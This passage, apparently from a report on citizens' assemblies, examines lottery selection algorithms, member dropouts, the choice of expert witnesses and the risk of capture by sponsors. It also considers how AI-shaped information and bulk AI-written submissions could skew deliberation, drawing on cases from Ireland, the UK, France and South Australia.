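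Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, combined the two aims in an algorithm called Goldilocks. In its basic version, it looks for the lottery with the lowest value of

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

If the average chance is 10 per cent, the highest 40 and the lowest 5, the score is 40/10 + 10/5 = 6. On real data, Goldilocks nearly matched Leximin on the lowest chance and the best possible result on the highest. It would therefore be a better choice than Leximin for an assembly with a strong lobby on one side. But if a thousand supporters of road charges describe themselves as opponents, the quotas will count them as opponents under any algorithm.

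### Maximally random panels

Leximin and Goldilocks control each person's chance of a seat, but many different lotteries can produce the same individual chances. Column generation produces one that uses relatively few panels. Two volunteers might therefore always or never be chosen together, only because of how the software built its list of panels.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give every valid panel the same chance instead. The idea is easy to explain: draw 100 volunteers blindly, check the quotas, and start again if any quota fails. Doing this literally would take far too long, so their program counts the valid panels in a clever order and draws from them directly. It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real lotteries and ran out of time on the other eight.

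In the tiny lottery above, seven pairs are valid, and six of them combine a city woman with a country man. Drawing one of the seven at random gives the city man and the country woman a 14 per cent chance each, compared with 25 per cent under Leximin. The same pattern appears across 47 real lotteries, where the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent with maximally random panels and 8 per cent with Leximin.

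In return, the panels are more varied. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by hiding one quota at a time, such as age, and checking how often the panel still met it. Leximin with column generation often had no chance of meeting the hidden quota, because none of the panels on its list met it. The same problem arises with any characteristic that an assembly's organiser doesn't ask about, including how much people rely on chatbots. A second version of the program keeps each person's chance of selection the same as under Leximin but spreads those chances over as many panels as possible. Its panels contained about 10 per cent more distinct combinations of characteristics than Leximin's, though it worked on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

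### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Organisers already struggle to recruit most of these groups, so a panel that met every quota when it was drawn can miss several by the first meeting.

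Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will drop out. Some draw a second panel. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations of three American assemblies, choosing half as many alternates as seats in advance worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool once the dropouts were known. Those simulations assumed that the organiser knew the true dropout rates. When the researchers used estimated rates and the actual dropouts, a simpler version that treated everyone as equally likely to leave did better in two of the three assemblies.

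The method is open to manipulation because it picks alternates by calculation, without a lottery. Someone who knows which groups tend to drop out could claim to belong to one and wait to be called. Assos and colleagues suggest drawing at random among equally good sets of alternates, where more than one exists. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortiton*, instead choose the original panel so that it should stay representative after people leave.

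### A fair draw copies a shared bias

Now suppose that everything works. Everyone who gets a letter accepts, answers truthfully and turns up. Before the lottery, though, AI-mediated information has moved public support for road charges from 50 to 56 per cent. (Six points is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and well above the one point that Velez and colleagues estimated for eight weeks of covert argument.)

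A random panel of 100 will contain 56 supporters on average, and the number will fall between 46 and 66 in about 19 lotteries out of 20. A panel of 1,000 would usually land between 53 and 59 per cent, and one of 10,000 between 55 and 57. Enlarging the panel reduces the random variation around 56 per cent but does not bring the average back towards the original 50.

The shift is more likely to give supporters a majority on a larger panel. With 100 members and an evenly split public, supporters have a 46 per cent chance of starting with a majority. At 56 per cent public support, that chance rises to about 87 per cent, and with 1,000 members it is over 99.9 per cent. Requiring 75 votes out of 100 for a recommendation offers some protection, because 56 supporters can't pass one alone, but they would have to win over 19 people instead of 25.

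An opinion quota, which helps against uneven volunteering, would make the problem slightly worse here. The organiser would take the target from a recent survey showing 56 per cent, and the quota would build the shift into every possible panel.

Whether the six points are an error depends on what caused them. The panel should reflect the change if chatbots gave people accurate facts about congestion that they hadn't known, but not if search summaries hid the cost to people on low incomes. The lottery has the same effect in both cases, so panel members could distinguish them only after the draw, for example through good evidence or discussion.

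### Why more members add so little

Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Critics usually question the assumption that members make their mistakes independently, since people who have read the same summaries tend to be wrong about the same things.

A standard formula shows how much this costs. Suppose members estimate how far a charge would cut traffic, and each estimate has variance σ², a measure of how widely it tends to miss. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

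σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Dividing σ² by this quantity gives the number of independent members who would be equally accurate:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 members and a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, an assembly is worth 100 / 5.95, or about 17, independent people. As membership grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no assembly could be worth more than 20 independent people.

For yes-or-no opinions, a correlation of 0.05 implies fairly large swings. Suppose AI-mediated information moves everyone's probability of supporting the charges up or down from 50 per cent by the same amount s, and nobody can predict the direction. The correlation is then s² / 0.25. The six-point shift in the last example gives a correlation of 0.0144, and a correlation of 0.05 would require a shift of about 11 points.

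| Members | Independent equivalent, six-point swings (ρ = 0.0144) | Independent equivalent, 11-point swings (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 14 |
| 100 | 41 | 17 |
| 200 | 52 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 20 |
| No limit | 69 | 20 |

Doubling an assembly from 100 to 200 members adds the equivalent of 11 independent people in the first case and between one and two in the second. The organiser might do more good by spending the money on finding out what the members have all read.

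The same problem limits majority votes. In the first section's example, 101 independent members who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach the right answer 98 per cent of the time. That result changes if the average stays at 60 per cent but members' accuracy on each question depends on what they have been reading. Suppose that on three questions out of four the available information is sound, and each member is right 65 per cent of the time. On the fourth, a falsehood has spread, and the figure drops to 45 per cent. The majority is now right only about 79 per cent of the time. A larger assembly would do slightly worse, because it would almost always get the fourth question wrong. Its accuracy would settle at 75 per cent, the share of questions on which its members have sound information.

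Random selection helps a little. Members of a random panel differ in job, age and region, and probably in what they read, so they may share fewer errors than a committee of transport officials. AI could reduce that advantage. In tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, language models from different companies mostly shifted people's posts in the same direction, so members who use different products could still pick up the same mistake.

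### What the lottery takes away

The lottery's clearest benefit, and the one advocates usually mention first, is that members don't have to worry about re-election. Procaccia notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that politicians often become braver once they decide not to stand again. But the lottery has no effect on beliefs that members picked up in good faith from a misleading source.

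The lottery also prevents anyone from knowing in advance which people to influence. In a country with 50 million adults, each person has on average a one in 500,000 chance of sitting on a panel of 100. To win over one future member before the invitations went out, an attacker would have to persuade about half a million people. Bribing that many people is hopeless. Persuading them with AI is more feasible because each extra message costs very little, but it amounts to running a national campaign.

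The protection weakens once the volunteers have replied, because the target shrinks from millions of people to a few hundred. Anyone who obtained the list of volunteers and knew the quotas could narrow the target further, because volunteers with rare combinations of characteristics are almost sure of a seat. In at least half of the 47 lotteries that de Azevedo and Gölz compared, at least one volunteer was almost certain to be chosen, whichever of four algorithms made the draw. Organisers therefore have reason to guard the list of volunteers as carefully as the list of members.

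The lottery can't prevent lobbying after the draw, when an attacker needs to reach only 100 people. A company could study each of them far more closely than any campaign studies a voter. If passing a recommendation takes 75 votes, 26 are enough to block it, so a company that wanted to keep things as they are would have an easier job than one that wanted change.

### Seven replacements in Ireland

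Ireland's national Citizens' Assembly, whose work on abortion preceded the 2018 referendum, shows how selection can fail. Red C, a polling company, sent interviewers to randomly chosen areas, where they called at every nth house and filled quotas for gender, age and social class. People could not volunteer or apply to join, and interviewers could not recruit friends or family members together.

In December 2017 and January 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly needed 13 replacements for members who had left. According to a statement from the assembly, one recruiter found seven of them by phone, through friends and family. All seven attended and voted at the meeting of 13 and 14 January on how Ireland should hold referendums. The assembly's staff discovered the problem afterwards through a random check, and the seven took no further part. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the polling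 company Red C apologised and suspended the recruiter.

The difficulty of searching over Christmas may explain the lapse better than anyone's views on referendums. The assembly had agreed to pay the recruiters more because the job was late and complicated, according to RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise*. Three other recruiters found the remaining six replacements by the proper method.

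Even so, the assembly's chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, announced that because of the seven improper recruits, nobody could determine the majority view on four questions. One of them, on voting over several days, had passed with 51 per cent, and another, on counting votes in referendums with more than two options, with 52 per cent. If 51 of 99 members had supported a proposal and all seven improper recruits were among them, only 44 of the other 92 members, or 48 per cent, would have supported it. A 75 per cent threshold would not have prevented this problem, because seven votes can also decide whether a proposal reaches 75 per cent.

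The damage to the assembly's reputation extended beyond the votes in which the seven took part. They were not involved in its recommendations on abortion, which it had finished months earlier. But the Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* describes how the Pro Life Campaign argued that the revelations cast doubt on the abortion referendum. During the abortion meetings, Laffoy had decided not to replace anyone who left after February 2017, because newcomers would have missed too much of the evidence. According to the Citizens’ Assembly's *Selection of members*, that left 95 members due to attend the April meeting. The panel was slightly smaller, but recruiters did not have to find replacements in a hurry just before the vote.

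## Expert witnesses, advocates and briefing materials

Laffoy was probably right to worry about newcomers who had missed the evidence. *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings* (Muradova, Walker and Colli, 2020) describes an Australian citizens' jury whose members stated their preferences at the start, after hearing the evidence, and again after discussing it. The significant change came after the evidence and before the discussion. Whoever picks the witnesses and writes the briefing for the road-charging assembly will therefore have considerable influence over its recommendations, even if they never speak to a member.

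### Who picks the witnesses

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody et al., 2020) compares three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland with nine other mini-publics on energy and the environment. It ranks five ways of choosing witnesses, from worst to best, by how much control the members have. The worst is for the commissioner to recommend the witnesses, and using an oversight panel is slightly better. Members have more say if they decide how the search should work, and more again if they choose from a list of willing candidates. The best is for members to name the people they want to hear.

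In all the cases that Roberts and colleagues compared, someone other than the members chose at least the first witnesses, usually because time and money were short. The longer processes gave members more choice. In 2016, a South Australian jury of 50 people considering the state's role in the nuclear industry picked its witnesses from a list of 85 people who had written to an official inquiry. A second jury, of 350 people, had a list of 200 names, 160 suggested by a group of interested parties and 40 by the members themselves.

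Members who choose their own witnesses may not know at the start what they need to find out. A member who has never heard that new road space tends to fill up with new traffic won't ask for a witness on the subject. Members may also call people who already agree with them.

Climate Assembly UK relied mostly on experts to choose its evidence and speakers. Six House of Commons committees commissioned the 108-member assembly, which met over six weekends in early 2020 to advise on how the UK could reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. According to Climate Assembly UK's *Speakers*, its "expert leads" listed the key questions on each topic, decided what range of evidence members needed, and drafted a list of speakers on the advice of an academic panel. An advisory panel and parliamentary staff then commented on the list, and the expert leads revised it and sent the invitations.

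In a critique for Net Zero Watch, a British campaign group, Pile claims that the expert leads had also appointed both panels, that almost all the speakers came from their personal networks, and that members were never told the speakers' backgrounds. Pile is hostile to the assembly, and wrongly says that government departments convened it. But if his claim about the panels is right, it matters, because people are a weak check on whoever appointed them. The assembly did publish its speakers' names and the instructions it gave them, which many assemblies do not do. Roberts et al. (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers select experts or the people who oversee them.

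The final list of witnesses also depends on who accepts. The organisers of the Scottish juries approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, one of whom was a member of the project's oversight board who stepped in because they could find nobody else. Two thirds of the candidates said they lacked time. The organisers had invited several women, but all seven witnesses were men. Organisers of a project in New Brunswick, Canada, approached 34 people and also got seven. None of the projects paid witnesses, so the people most likely to accept had a strong interest in the subject or an employer who would pay them to attend.

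### Balance between sides and accuracy

Organisers usually promise evidence that is balanced, meaning that each side gets a fair hearing, and accurate, meaning that what members hear is true and gives a fair picture of what is known. These aims conflict when one side relies on a claim the evidence doesn't support.

The organisers of Climate Assembly UK treated whether climate change is real and caused by people as a scientific question and ruled it out of scope. Some members were outspoken sceptics who tried to win others over, and on the third weekend one member complained of "being steered in directions with the information we're being given". In their Parliament-commissioned *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021) suggest that the decision about scope may explain some of this distrust. Giving sceptics equal time would have satisfied a simple rule of balance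 but misled members about the state of the science. The organisers were right to put accuracy first, but doing so may have lost them the trust of some of the people they most needed to convince.

The same power can be used to exclude questions that have no settled scientific answer. Parliament also told the organisers which topics to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and the emissions from making imported goods. Freight can't have been left out for reasons of accuracy, and members asked why it was missing.

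The effect on shops might be the hard case for the road-charging assembly. Suppose ten good studies have measured sales in cities with charges, and eight found little change while two found losses. A transport economist cites the eight and a shopkeepers' association cites the two. If they get equal time and nobody explains that most of the studies found little change, members may conclude that researchers are evenly divided. If the content group tells the association to leave out its two studies, the association can fairly say it was silenced.

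Assemblies can have different speakers explain the evidence and argue for a position. Climate Assembly UK asked some speakers to be "informants", who explained the range of views or options on a topic, and others to be "advocates", who argued for their own position or their organisation's. An informant on shops could describe all ten studies before the economist and the association argued about how to interpret them.

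Expert evidence helps only if members trust the witnesses. Each Scottish jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against, and one "neutral" witness who gave the background. Members found the neutral witness helpful, but both they and the other witnesses doubted his neutrality. One witness complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him", since only the advocates had opponents. The advocates were no easier to assess, because those in favour all worked for a renewable energy company or trade body, and every witness considered his own evidence sound and that of the others weak.

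Evaluators usually measure balance by asking people whether they noticed any bias. After each of the first three weekends of Climate Assembly UK, more than 65 per cent of members agreed that the information was fair and balanced, as did 16 of 20 witnesses. By the fourth weekend, 74.5 per cent of members trusted the information "very much" or "quite a lot". Still, members can't notice that an argument has been left out if they have never heard of it. Witnesses may be better placed to notice, and one who disagreed that the information was balanced reported being "somewhat directed" to present a view they did not hold.

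### Checking briefings and slides

The Scottish organisers wrote a handbook from published sources, had the overseeing board check it, and gave it to members after the first of the two Saturdays. They had less control over what witnesses said. They asked all seven witnesses to send their slides in advance, which would have made it possible to screen the evidence, but none did. They didn't explicitly ask for references, and few witnesses offered links to further material. Some witnesses then made claims they couldn't support. Three of them later said that the organisers should have screened the evidence.

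Climate Assembly UK did more checking. The expert leads drafted the written briefings, and according to Climate Assembly UK, its advisory panel commented on them and on the questions members would vote on. The organisers also offered to review witnesses' slides, mainly to see whether people would understand them, but not every witness accepted. Checking became easier when the pandemic moved the last three weekends online, because witnesses recorded their talks beforehand and the organisers could ask for additions.

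Roberts and colleagues are wary of vetting testimony because witnesses need to be free to decide what to say. They prefer to put recordings or transcripts online, where outside experts can find mistakes. The weeks between meetings are a good time for this checking. But a correction helps only if members hear about it before they vote, so organisers also need a procedure for receiving corrections and passing them on.

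On the second Saturday in Scotland, when the witnesses had gone, two organisers acted as "information officers". They answered members' questions and stepped in if a false belief was affecting the discussion, but they could refer only to the handbook and the witnesses' presentations. This rule stopped them from adding their own views, but if the handbook and the witnesses had shared a mistake, the officers would have repeated it.

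### Do members learn or defer?

An assembly member who has learned from a transport economist can explain why the economist expects traffic to fall and what might prove the forecast wrong, while a member who defers accepts the forecast because an economist made it. Both will give the same answer in a survey, so a shift towards the witnesses' opinions could be a sign of learning or deference. Members' judgement is independent only if they have learned from the witnesses rather than deferred to them, at least on the points that decide a recommendation.

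By the end of Climate Assembly UK, 59 per cent of the members who answered the surveys rated their knowledge of climate change higher than they had at the start. Members also did better on four true-or-false questions, such as whether burning fossil fuels is the main cause of rising carbon dioxide. The questions came from material presented on the first weekend, so they tested whether members had taken in the basics, not whether they could judge a witness's argument about, say, hydrogen boilers.

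Members' average rating of how hard it would be to reach net zero by 2050 also fell, from 5.45 to 4.17 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 7 (difficult). Members said the expert panels had influenced them slightly more than other members had.

Elstub and colleagues looked for signs of this influence by coding 1,036 contributions to small-group discussions, taken from one session each weekend. At the in-person weekends, members hardly ever mentioned expert opinion. Online, 17.7 per cent of contributions supported an expert's view and 80.8 per cent didn't refer to one, so at most 1.5 per cent mentioned an expert without agreeing. These figures can't show whether members were deferring to experts or whether the later topics were more technical and the witnesses mostly right.

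The vote on carbon capture and storage, a technology that traps carbon dioxide and buries it, is better evidence that members could resist pressure. Some members felt that the evidence they heard was pushing them towards the technology, but the assembly was still reluctant to support it. A civil servant who spoke to the evaluators thought that members would probably have voted for it if they had realised that the country would need it even with everything else they recommended. So members may have been exercising independent judgement, or they may have missed an important fact.

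Members had less independence in deciding what to vote on. In one topic group, the expert leads drew up three future scenarios for members to choose between. One member didn't recognise them as coming from the group's earlier discussions and refused to take part in the first vote. Members who are given finished scenarios are less likely to propose others. The form of the evidence can also affect how far members question existing policy, according to research summarised in CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre on climate and society.

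### An experiment on the order of witnesses

In March 2021, researchers in Finland tested whether members simply follow the experts they hear. They ran a weekend-long online mini-public on Covid-19 restrictions with 70 people, split into two groups of 35. One group questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday and two health experts on Sunday. The other group questioned the same experts in the opposite order. Members received no lectures or briefing. They wrote questions in small groups, put them to the experts in a full session, and then discussed the answers.

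The researchers expected the health experts to make members more favourable to restrictions, and the law professor and the sociologist to make them more critical. They also expected the first pair to have more influence than the second. They combined members' ratings of five restrictions, such as closing schools, into a score from 0 to 50. The average began at about 36 and rose slightly in both groups. After Saturday it had risen 0.66 points more in the group that had heard the law professor and the sociologist. This difference was the opposite of the prediction, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

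The expected pattern did appear on one question. On Saturday, members who heard the health experts first moved towards binding rules and away from recommendations, then moved back on Sunday after hearing the other pair. The experts' fields also influenced members' questions. Members asked the health experts about vaccines and virus variants, and put most of their questions about the side effects of restrictions to the other two.

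This is encouraging, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and 64 per cent of the members were highly educated, compared with 23 per cent of the population. Both groups had also heard both pairs by the end, so Sunday's session could have undone the effect of Saturday's. That could not happen in an assembly whose witnesses all lean the same way.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt members' accounts of how much they learned. In the group that met the law professor first, 71 per cent said at the end that they understood the subject better than before, but the group's average score on a factual test had risen only from 32.9 to 33.0 out of 40. Members may have learned things the test didn't cover, but evaluators who rely on members' ratings of their own learning could be measuring confidence rather than knowledge.

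### What moved the Irish assembly

The Irish Citizens' Assembly heard 21 speakers on climate change and made 13 recommendations, including a higher carbon tax and a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming. Muradova and colleagues studied why the assembly adopted some speakers' proposals and ignored others. They watched recordings of the speeches and coded how well each speaker communicated, for example by telling stories, using plain language and connecting the subject to daily life. They then compared the speakers' proposals with the final recommendations to find which combinations of conditions went together with adoption.

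Speakers had to communicate well to get most of their proposals adopted, but that wasn't enough. It also helped if other speakers repeated their proposals. Experts did well when they made many proposals, and non-experts did well with a single simple message that nobody else had presented.

A witness with sound evidence and a dull delivery may therefore have less influence than a better speaker. But the study can't prove that style or repetition changed anyone's mind. Several speakers may have repeated a proposal, and members may have adopted it, because it was a good one. With 21 speakers, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

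The assembly's work on abortion is even harder to interpret. Over five weekends, members read briefing papers and heard experts, campaign groups and people with personal experience. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) found that most members favoured more liberal laws at the start, though a fair number were undecided, and that the assembly moved further in that direction. The evidence may have persuaded them, but much of the public already agreed. In a survey in early 2017, 62 per cent favoured repealing the constitutional ban.

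A comparison group helps to isolate the effect of the evidence. *Does talking matter?* compared members of another Irish assembly with people who received the same information but did not discuss it. It found that discussion had an effect of its own, beyond what members learned from witnesses. *Seeing the other side* (Muradova, 2020) offers one explanation, based on the Irish Citizens' Assembly and a laboratory experiment. People make more reflective judgements when they imagine another person's situation, and a mixture of factual argument and personal stories encourages them to do so. If that is right, the road-charging assembly has reason to hear from the disabled driver even if the economist knows more about traffic.

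The effects of taking part can last. Resilience, a website about environmental issues, reports that researchers surveyed members of Climate Assembly UK again in 2021 and 2022 and found that their concern about climate change had continued to grow. This makes it less likely that members had expressed concern only to be polite to the experts. It doesn't show that they had judged the evidence well, because mistaken beliefs can also last.

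### When both campaigns testify

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, an official part of the state's ballot initiative process, the campaigns for and against a proposed law present their own evidence to a small panel. The panel then writes a statement for voters.

Roberts and colleagues describe a review held in Jackson County in April 2014, on a proposal to ban the growing of some genetically engineered plants. Twenty members met for four consecutive days. The reviews begin with an exercise in weighing competing arguments, in which members practise distinguishing disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. On the second and third days, three advocates for the ban and two against it made their cases, then answered questions as a panel. In some reviews, advocates have also called their own witnesses.

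When assembly members question both sides together, each campaign has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose opponents of road charges say the scheme will cost drivers £900 a year. That figure is correct for somebody who pays £4 on 225 days. Supporters of the charges will want to point out that most drivers enter the city far less often, and a member can immediately ask the opponents how many people would really pay £900.

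This way of testing claims depends on both campaigns taking part. In Jackson County, the official campaign for the ban took part, but the organisers had to find opponents of the ban themselves. Speakers chosen this way may not know their side's best arguments, and the campaign on that side can later say that they never represented it. A campaign that expects to lose the argument therefore has some reason not to take part.

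The reviews have also had trouble with factual disputes that the two campaigns can't settle. Organisers found it particularly hard to recruit witnesses who weren't advocates, and when they succeeded, campaign groups questioned the witnesses' neutrality. The evaluators concluded that members didn't need a third session of evidence and would have done better to spend the time with more background witnesses.

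Without such help, members may have to judge the speaker instead of the claim. In the Scottish juries, how well witnesses handled questions affected whether members believed them, especially when witnesses contradicted each other. Roberts and colleagues did find that members concentrated on facts and kept asking for clarification. But if two confident witnesses disagree about a number and neither gives a source, more questions won't establish who is right.

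### Witnesses who share an AI summary

Cross-examination tests only the claims that somebody in the room disputes. Suppose the economist, the shopkeepers' association and the content group all prepare by asking an AI system to summarise the research on road charges, and every summary leaves out a study showing that night-shift workers pay the most. The two witnesses will argue about shops and traffic, but nobody will mention night-shift workers, even though the panel is balanced. Using different AI products might not help, since the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly shared the same slant.

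If the errors of five witnesses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from the previous section makes them equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent witnesses. Ten witnesses would be equivalent to about 1.8, so an organiser who doubled the number would gain almost nothing. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real correlation.

Shared summaries could also make weak claims more persuasive. If repetition helped proposals succeed in Ireland, members may treat a repeated claim as confirmed. This is reasonable when five witnesses have reached the same conclusion separately, but not when all five have read the same summary. Members can't tell which has happened unless they ask the witnesses where they got their information.

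AI may make the hearings fairer in another way. One of the Scottish witnesses objected that industry could afford "slick presentations" that voluntary groups couldn't match. A small charity can now use a chatbot to produce clear slides in an afternoon.

Organisers might also be tempted to use AI in place of witnesses they can't find. People with direct experience of an issue rarely testify. The Scottish board chose none, although at least half of the witnesses thought hearing from ordinary residents would have improved the sessions. It would be easy to have a language model play a disabled driver. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) includes a warning against simulations that replace real participation, on the grounds that a good policy can't make up for leaving people out of the decision. A simulated driver would also have to invent an answer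 if a member asked how long it takes to get from the nearest free car park to the hospital.

### Public submissions written in bulk

Many assemblies also invite the public to send in written evidence. The Irish assembly received more than 1,200 submissions on climate change. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 200 hours, far more than any member has, so members see a selection or a summary.

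A campaign with a language model could add 10,000 submissions, each worded differently and signed with a different name. This would do most harm if the organiser reported how many submissions were for and against, because members would take the campaign's output for public opinion. Even if nobody counted, members could miss letters they need to see, such as one from a home carer who would have to pay the charge six times a day, because these are much harder to find among 11,200 submissions than among 1,200.

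Submissions can also influence the choice of witnesses. The first South Australian jury chose its witnesses from people who had written to the official inquiry. If a campaign had got another 85 of its supporters to write and all of them had been listed, they would have made up half the names. A chatbot could help to recruit such supporters, who, unlike invented people, can turn up to testify. Some theorists want mini-publics to hear everyone who asks to give evidence, so that organisers can't pick a biased panel, but this would leave members more exposed to a well-organised campaign.

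Software that tries to detect AI-written text would be a poor way to filter evidence. A home carer who writes badly, or in a second language, may have good reason to ask a chatbot for help, and using one does not make her evidence less true. The organiser needs to know whether she is a real person and whether her facts are right.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Climate Assembly UK, the Oregon reviews and several Australian juries gave members some training in how to assess evidence. The Scottish juries didn't, and their organisers later recommended it. Other projects have had witnesses move between small groups, where members could ask follow-up questions, or have brought in a "technical friend" to explain jargon. Members seem to like these methods, but Roberts and colleagues found that organisers had experimented too little for anyone to know which work best.

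Letting members write the questions has somewhat better support. The Finnish researchers think it may explain why their experts had so little influence, since members found out what they wanted to know instead of what an expert wanted to tell them. The researchers didn't compare it with lectures, so this remains a plausible guess. Members' questions would also help less when all the witnesses leave out the same thing, because members seldom ask about something that neither they nor the witnesses have heard of.

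To deal with AI summaries, an organiser could require a source for every factual claim and have someone read the original study. The content group could also ask one researcher to list the main findings without using AI, and compare that list with the briefing. Providing sources would need to be a condition of speaking, given how the Scottish witnesses responded to a request for their slides.

The organiser could give members a list of the different arguments made in public submissions, with examples, without saying how many submissions made each one. Ten thousand versions of one argument would then appear as one entry. If whoever compiles the list uses AI, an unusual letter could be left out. The organiser could reduce that risk by letting members read a random sample of the original submissions and by telephoning some of the people who signed them.

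## How commissioners, sponsors and organisers can capture an assembly

Random samples and phone calls help only if the organiser wants members to hear what the public wrote. An organiser can run an honest lottery, invite real experts and still deliver the result somebody wanted. Capture means control of an assembly's outcome by a party with a stake in it, and it doesn't require bribes or false statements. For the road-charging assembly, the most obvious party that might capture it is the company that sells toll cameras, but it could just as easily be the transport ministry, if its officials have spent two years planning the charges.

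Such a party has six openings.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | How a ministry that wants road charges could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Commissioner | Ask how to charge drivers, and leave out whether to |
| The budget | Commissioner or sponsor | Pay for two weekends, too few to study alternatives |
| The contractor | Commissioner | Hire a firm that relies on the ministry for its next job |
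| The witness list | Organiser and content group | Invite three polished supporters and one nervous opponent |
| Contact with members | Organiser | Have the minister drop in on the evening before the vote |
| The response | Commissioner | Adopt the convenient recommendations and file the rest |

Each of these moves looks like ordinary administration, so outsiders find capture easy to allege and hard to prove.

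### Slanted material in a British consultation

After a public consultation, the British government announced in July 2006 that nuclear power had a role in the country's future energy supply. In February 2007 the High Court ruled that the consultation had been "manifestly inadequate and unfair", according to *Opinion Leader Research*, an entry in Powerbase, a wiki about lobbying. The government had to consult again, and hired a research firm, Opinion Leader, to run meetings in September 2007 at which more than 1,100 members of the public saw presentations on nuclear power and gave their views. The meetings were much shorter than a citizens' assembly but used the same method.

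Greenpeace and three other environmental groups withdrew, claiming the government was distorting the evidence. Greenpeace (2007) then sent a 33-page complaint to the standards board of the Market Research Society, the professional body for market researchers.

A year later the Market Research Standards Board upheld the complaint "in one respect", ruling that Opinion Leader had breached a rule against leading respondents. Some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, and the board found that this had created "a material risk of respondents being led towards a particular answer".

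Others claimed more than the board found. Greenpeace said in its press notice, *Official ruling* (2008), that the pollsters had "fixed" the consultation. The Conservatives, then in opposition, accused ministers of "gerrymandering" and of hiring a firm with links to the prime minister's personal pollster, according to The Independent's *PM 'used crony to fix nuclear power inquiry'*. The board's finding concerned the firm's conduct, so it does not show that any minister asked for slanted material. A risk of leading people also doesn't prove that they were led. Proof would have required showing balanced material to a similar group and comparing the answers.

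Opinion Leader rejected the finding. Its co-founder Viki Cooke called the board "not competent to assess" deliberative methods, according to Research Live's *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods* (2008). Her objection has some merit, because rules for opinion surveys assume that the researcher should not influence people's opinions, whereas a deliberative event gives them information that may change their minds. But the information should be held to a stricter standard for that very reason.

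The check on Opinion Leader only just worked. The board could investigate because the firm belonged to the society's scheme for companies, and a contractor outside the scheme could have ignored it. The ruling came 13 months after Greenpeace first complained, and by then the government had decided to allow new nuclear power stations. Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* reported the energy department's reply that the criticism "does not undermine our decision". The department also withheld some of its records about the complaint from a member of the public who asked for them. The country's information regulator upheld a challenge to this in June 2010, according to the ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2010). If the government had published the presentations a month before the meetings, Greenpeace could have objected while its objections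 still mattered.

### Experts and organisers in the French convention

President Emmanuel Macron commissioned France's Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over fuel taxes. Between October 2019 and June 2020, its 150 members looked for socially fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. A governance committee steered the work, technical experts advised on the members' ideas, and a legal committee helped turn them into draft laws. The convention produced 149 proposals.

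Critics alleged that specialists had steered the members and that the proposals were less the work of ordinary citizens than they appeared. A team of more than twenty researchers had observed the convention and collected data on it. Their paper, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey et al., 2022), found that the steering bodies contributed significantly, but that this did not impair the members' "agency, creativity and freedom of choice".

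The study is good evidence that members were not puppets, but weaker evidence that they would have written similar proposals with different advisers. Suppose some members want to ban advertisements for large cars, but drop the idea when a lawyer tells them that the courts would strike the ban down. Nobody has forced them, and the lawyer may well be right, but only another lawyer could tell whether the advice was sound or a convenient way to get rid of the idea. The researchers also had no convention without steering bodies to use as a comparison.

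In *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, written for the French think tank Terra Nova, two of the organisers warn that governments could turn future conventions into "mere communication tools". Their role put them in a good position to see this danger, but made them less able to judge their own part in the work.

Macron also had access to members that no lobbyist could get. In January 2020 he visited the convention and answered their questions in public. Members had good reason to ask whether he would keep his promises. But people who know that the president will decide what happens to their proposals may start to write ones he would accept.

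What happened afterwards is much less disputed. Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations, but he rejected three when he received them, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. The commissioner thus had more influence on the outcome than the experts did. Giraudet and colleagues call for firmer rules, set in advance, on what a government must do with an assembly's proposals.

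### The jury that said no in South Australia

In May 2016 an official inquiry told the government of South Australia that storing other countries' nuclear waste could earn the state more than 100 billion Australian dollars. The premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested, and commissioned the two citizens' juries whose choice of witnesses the previous section discussed. The second, larger jury had to decide under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue this "opportunity".

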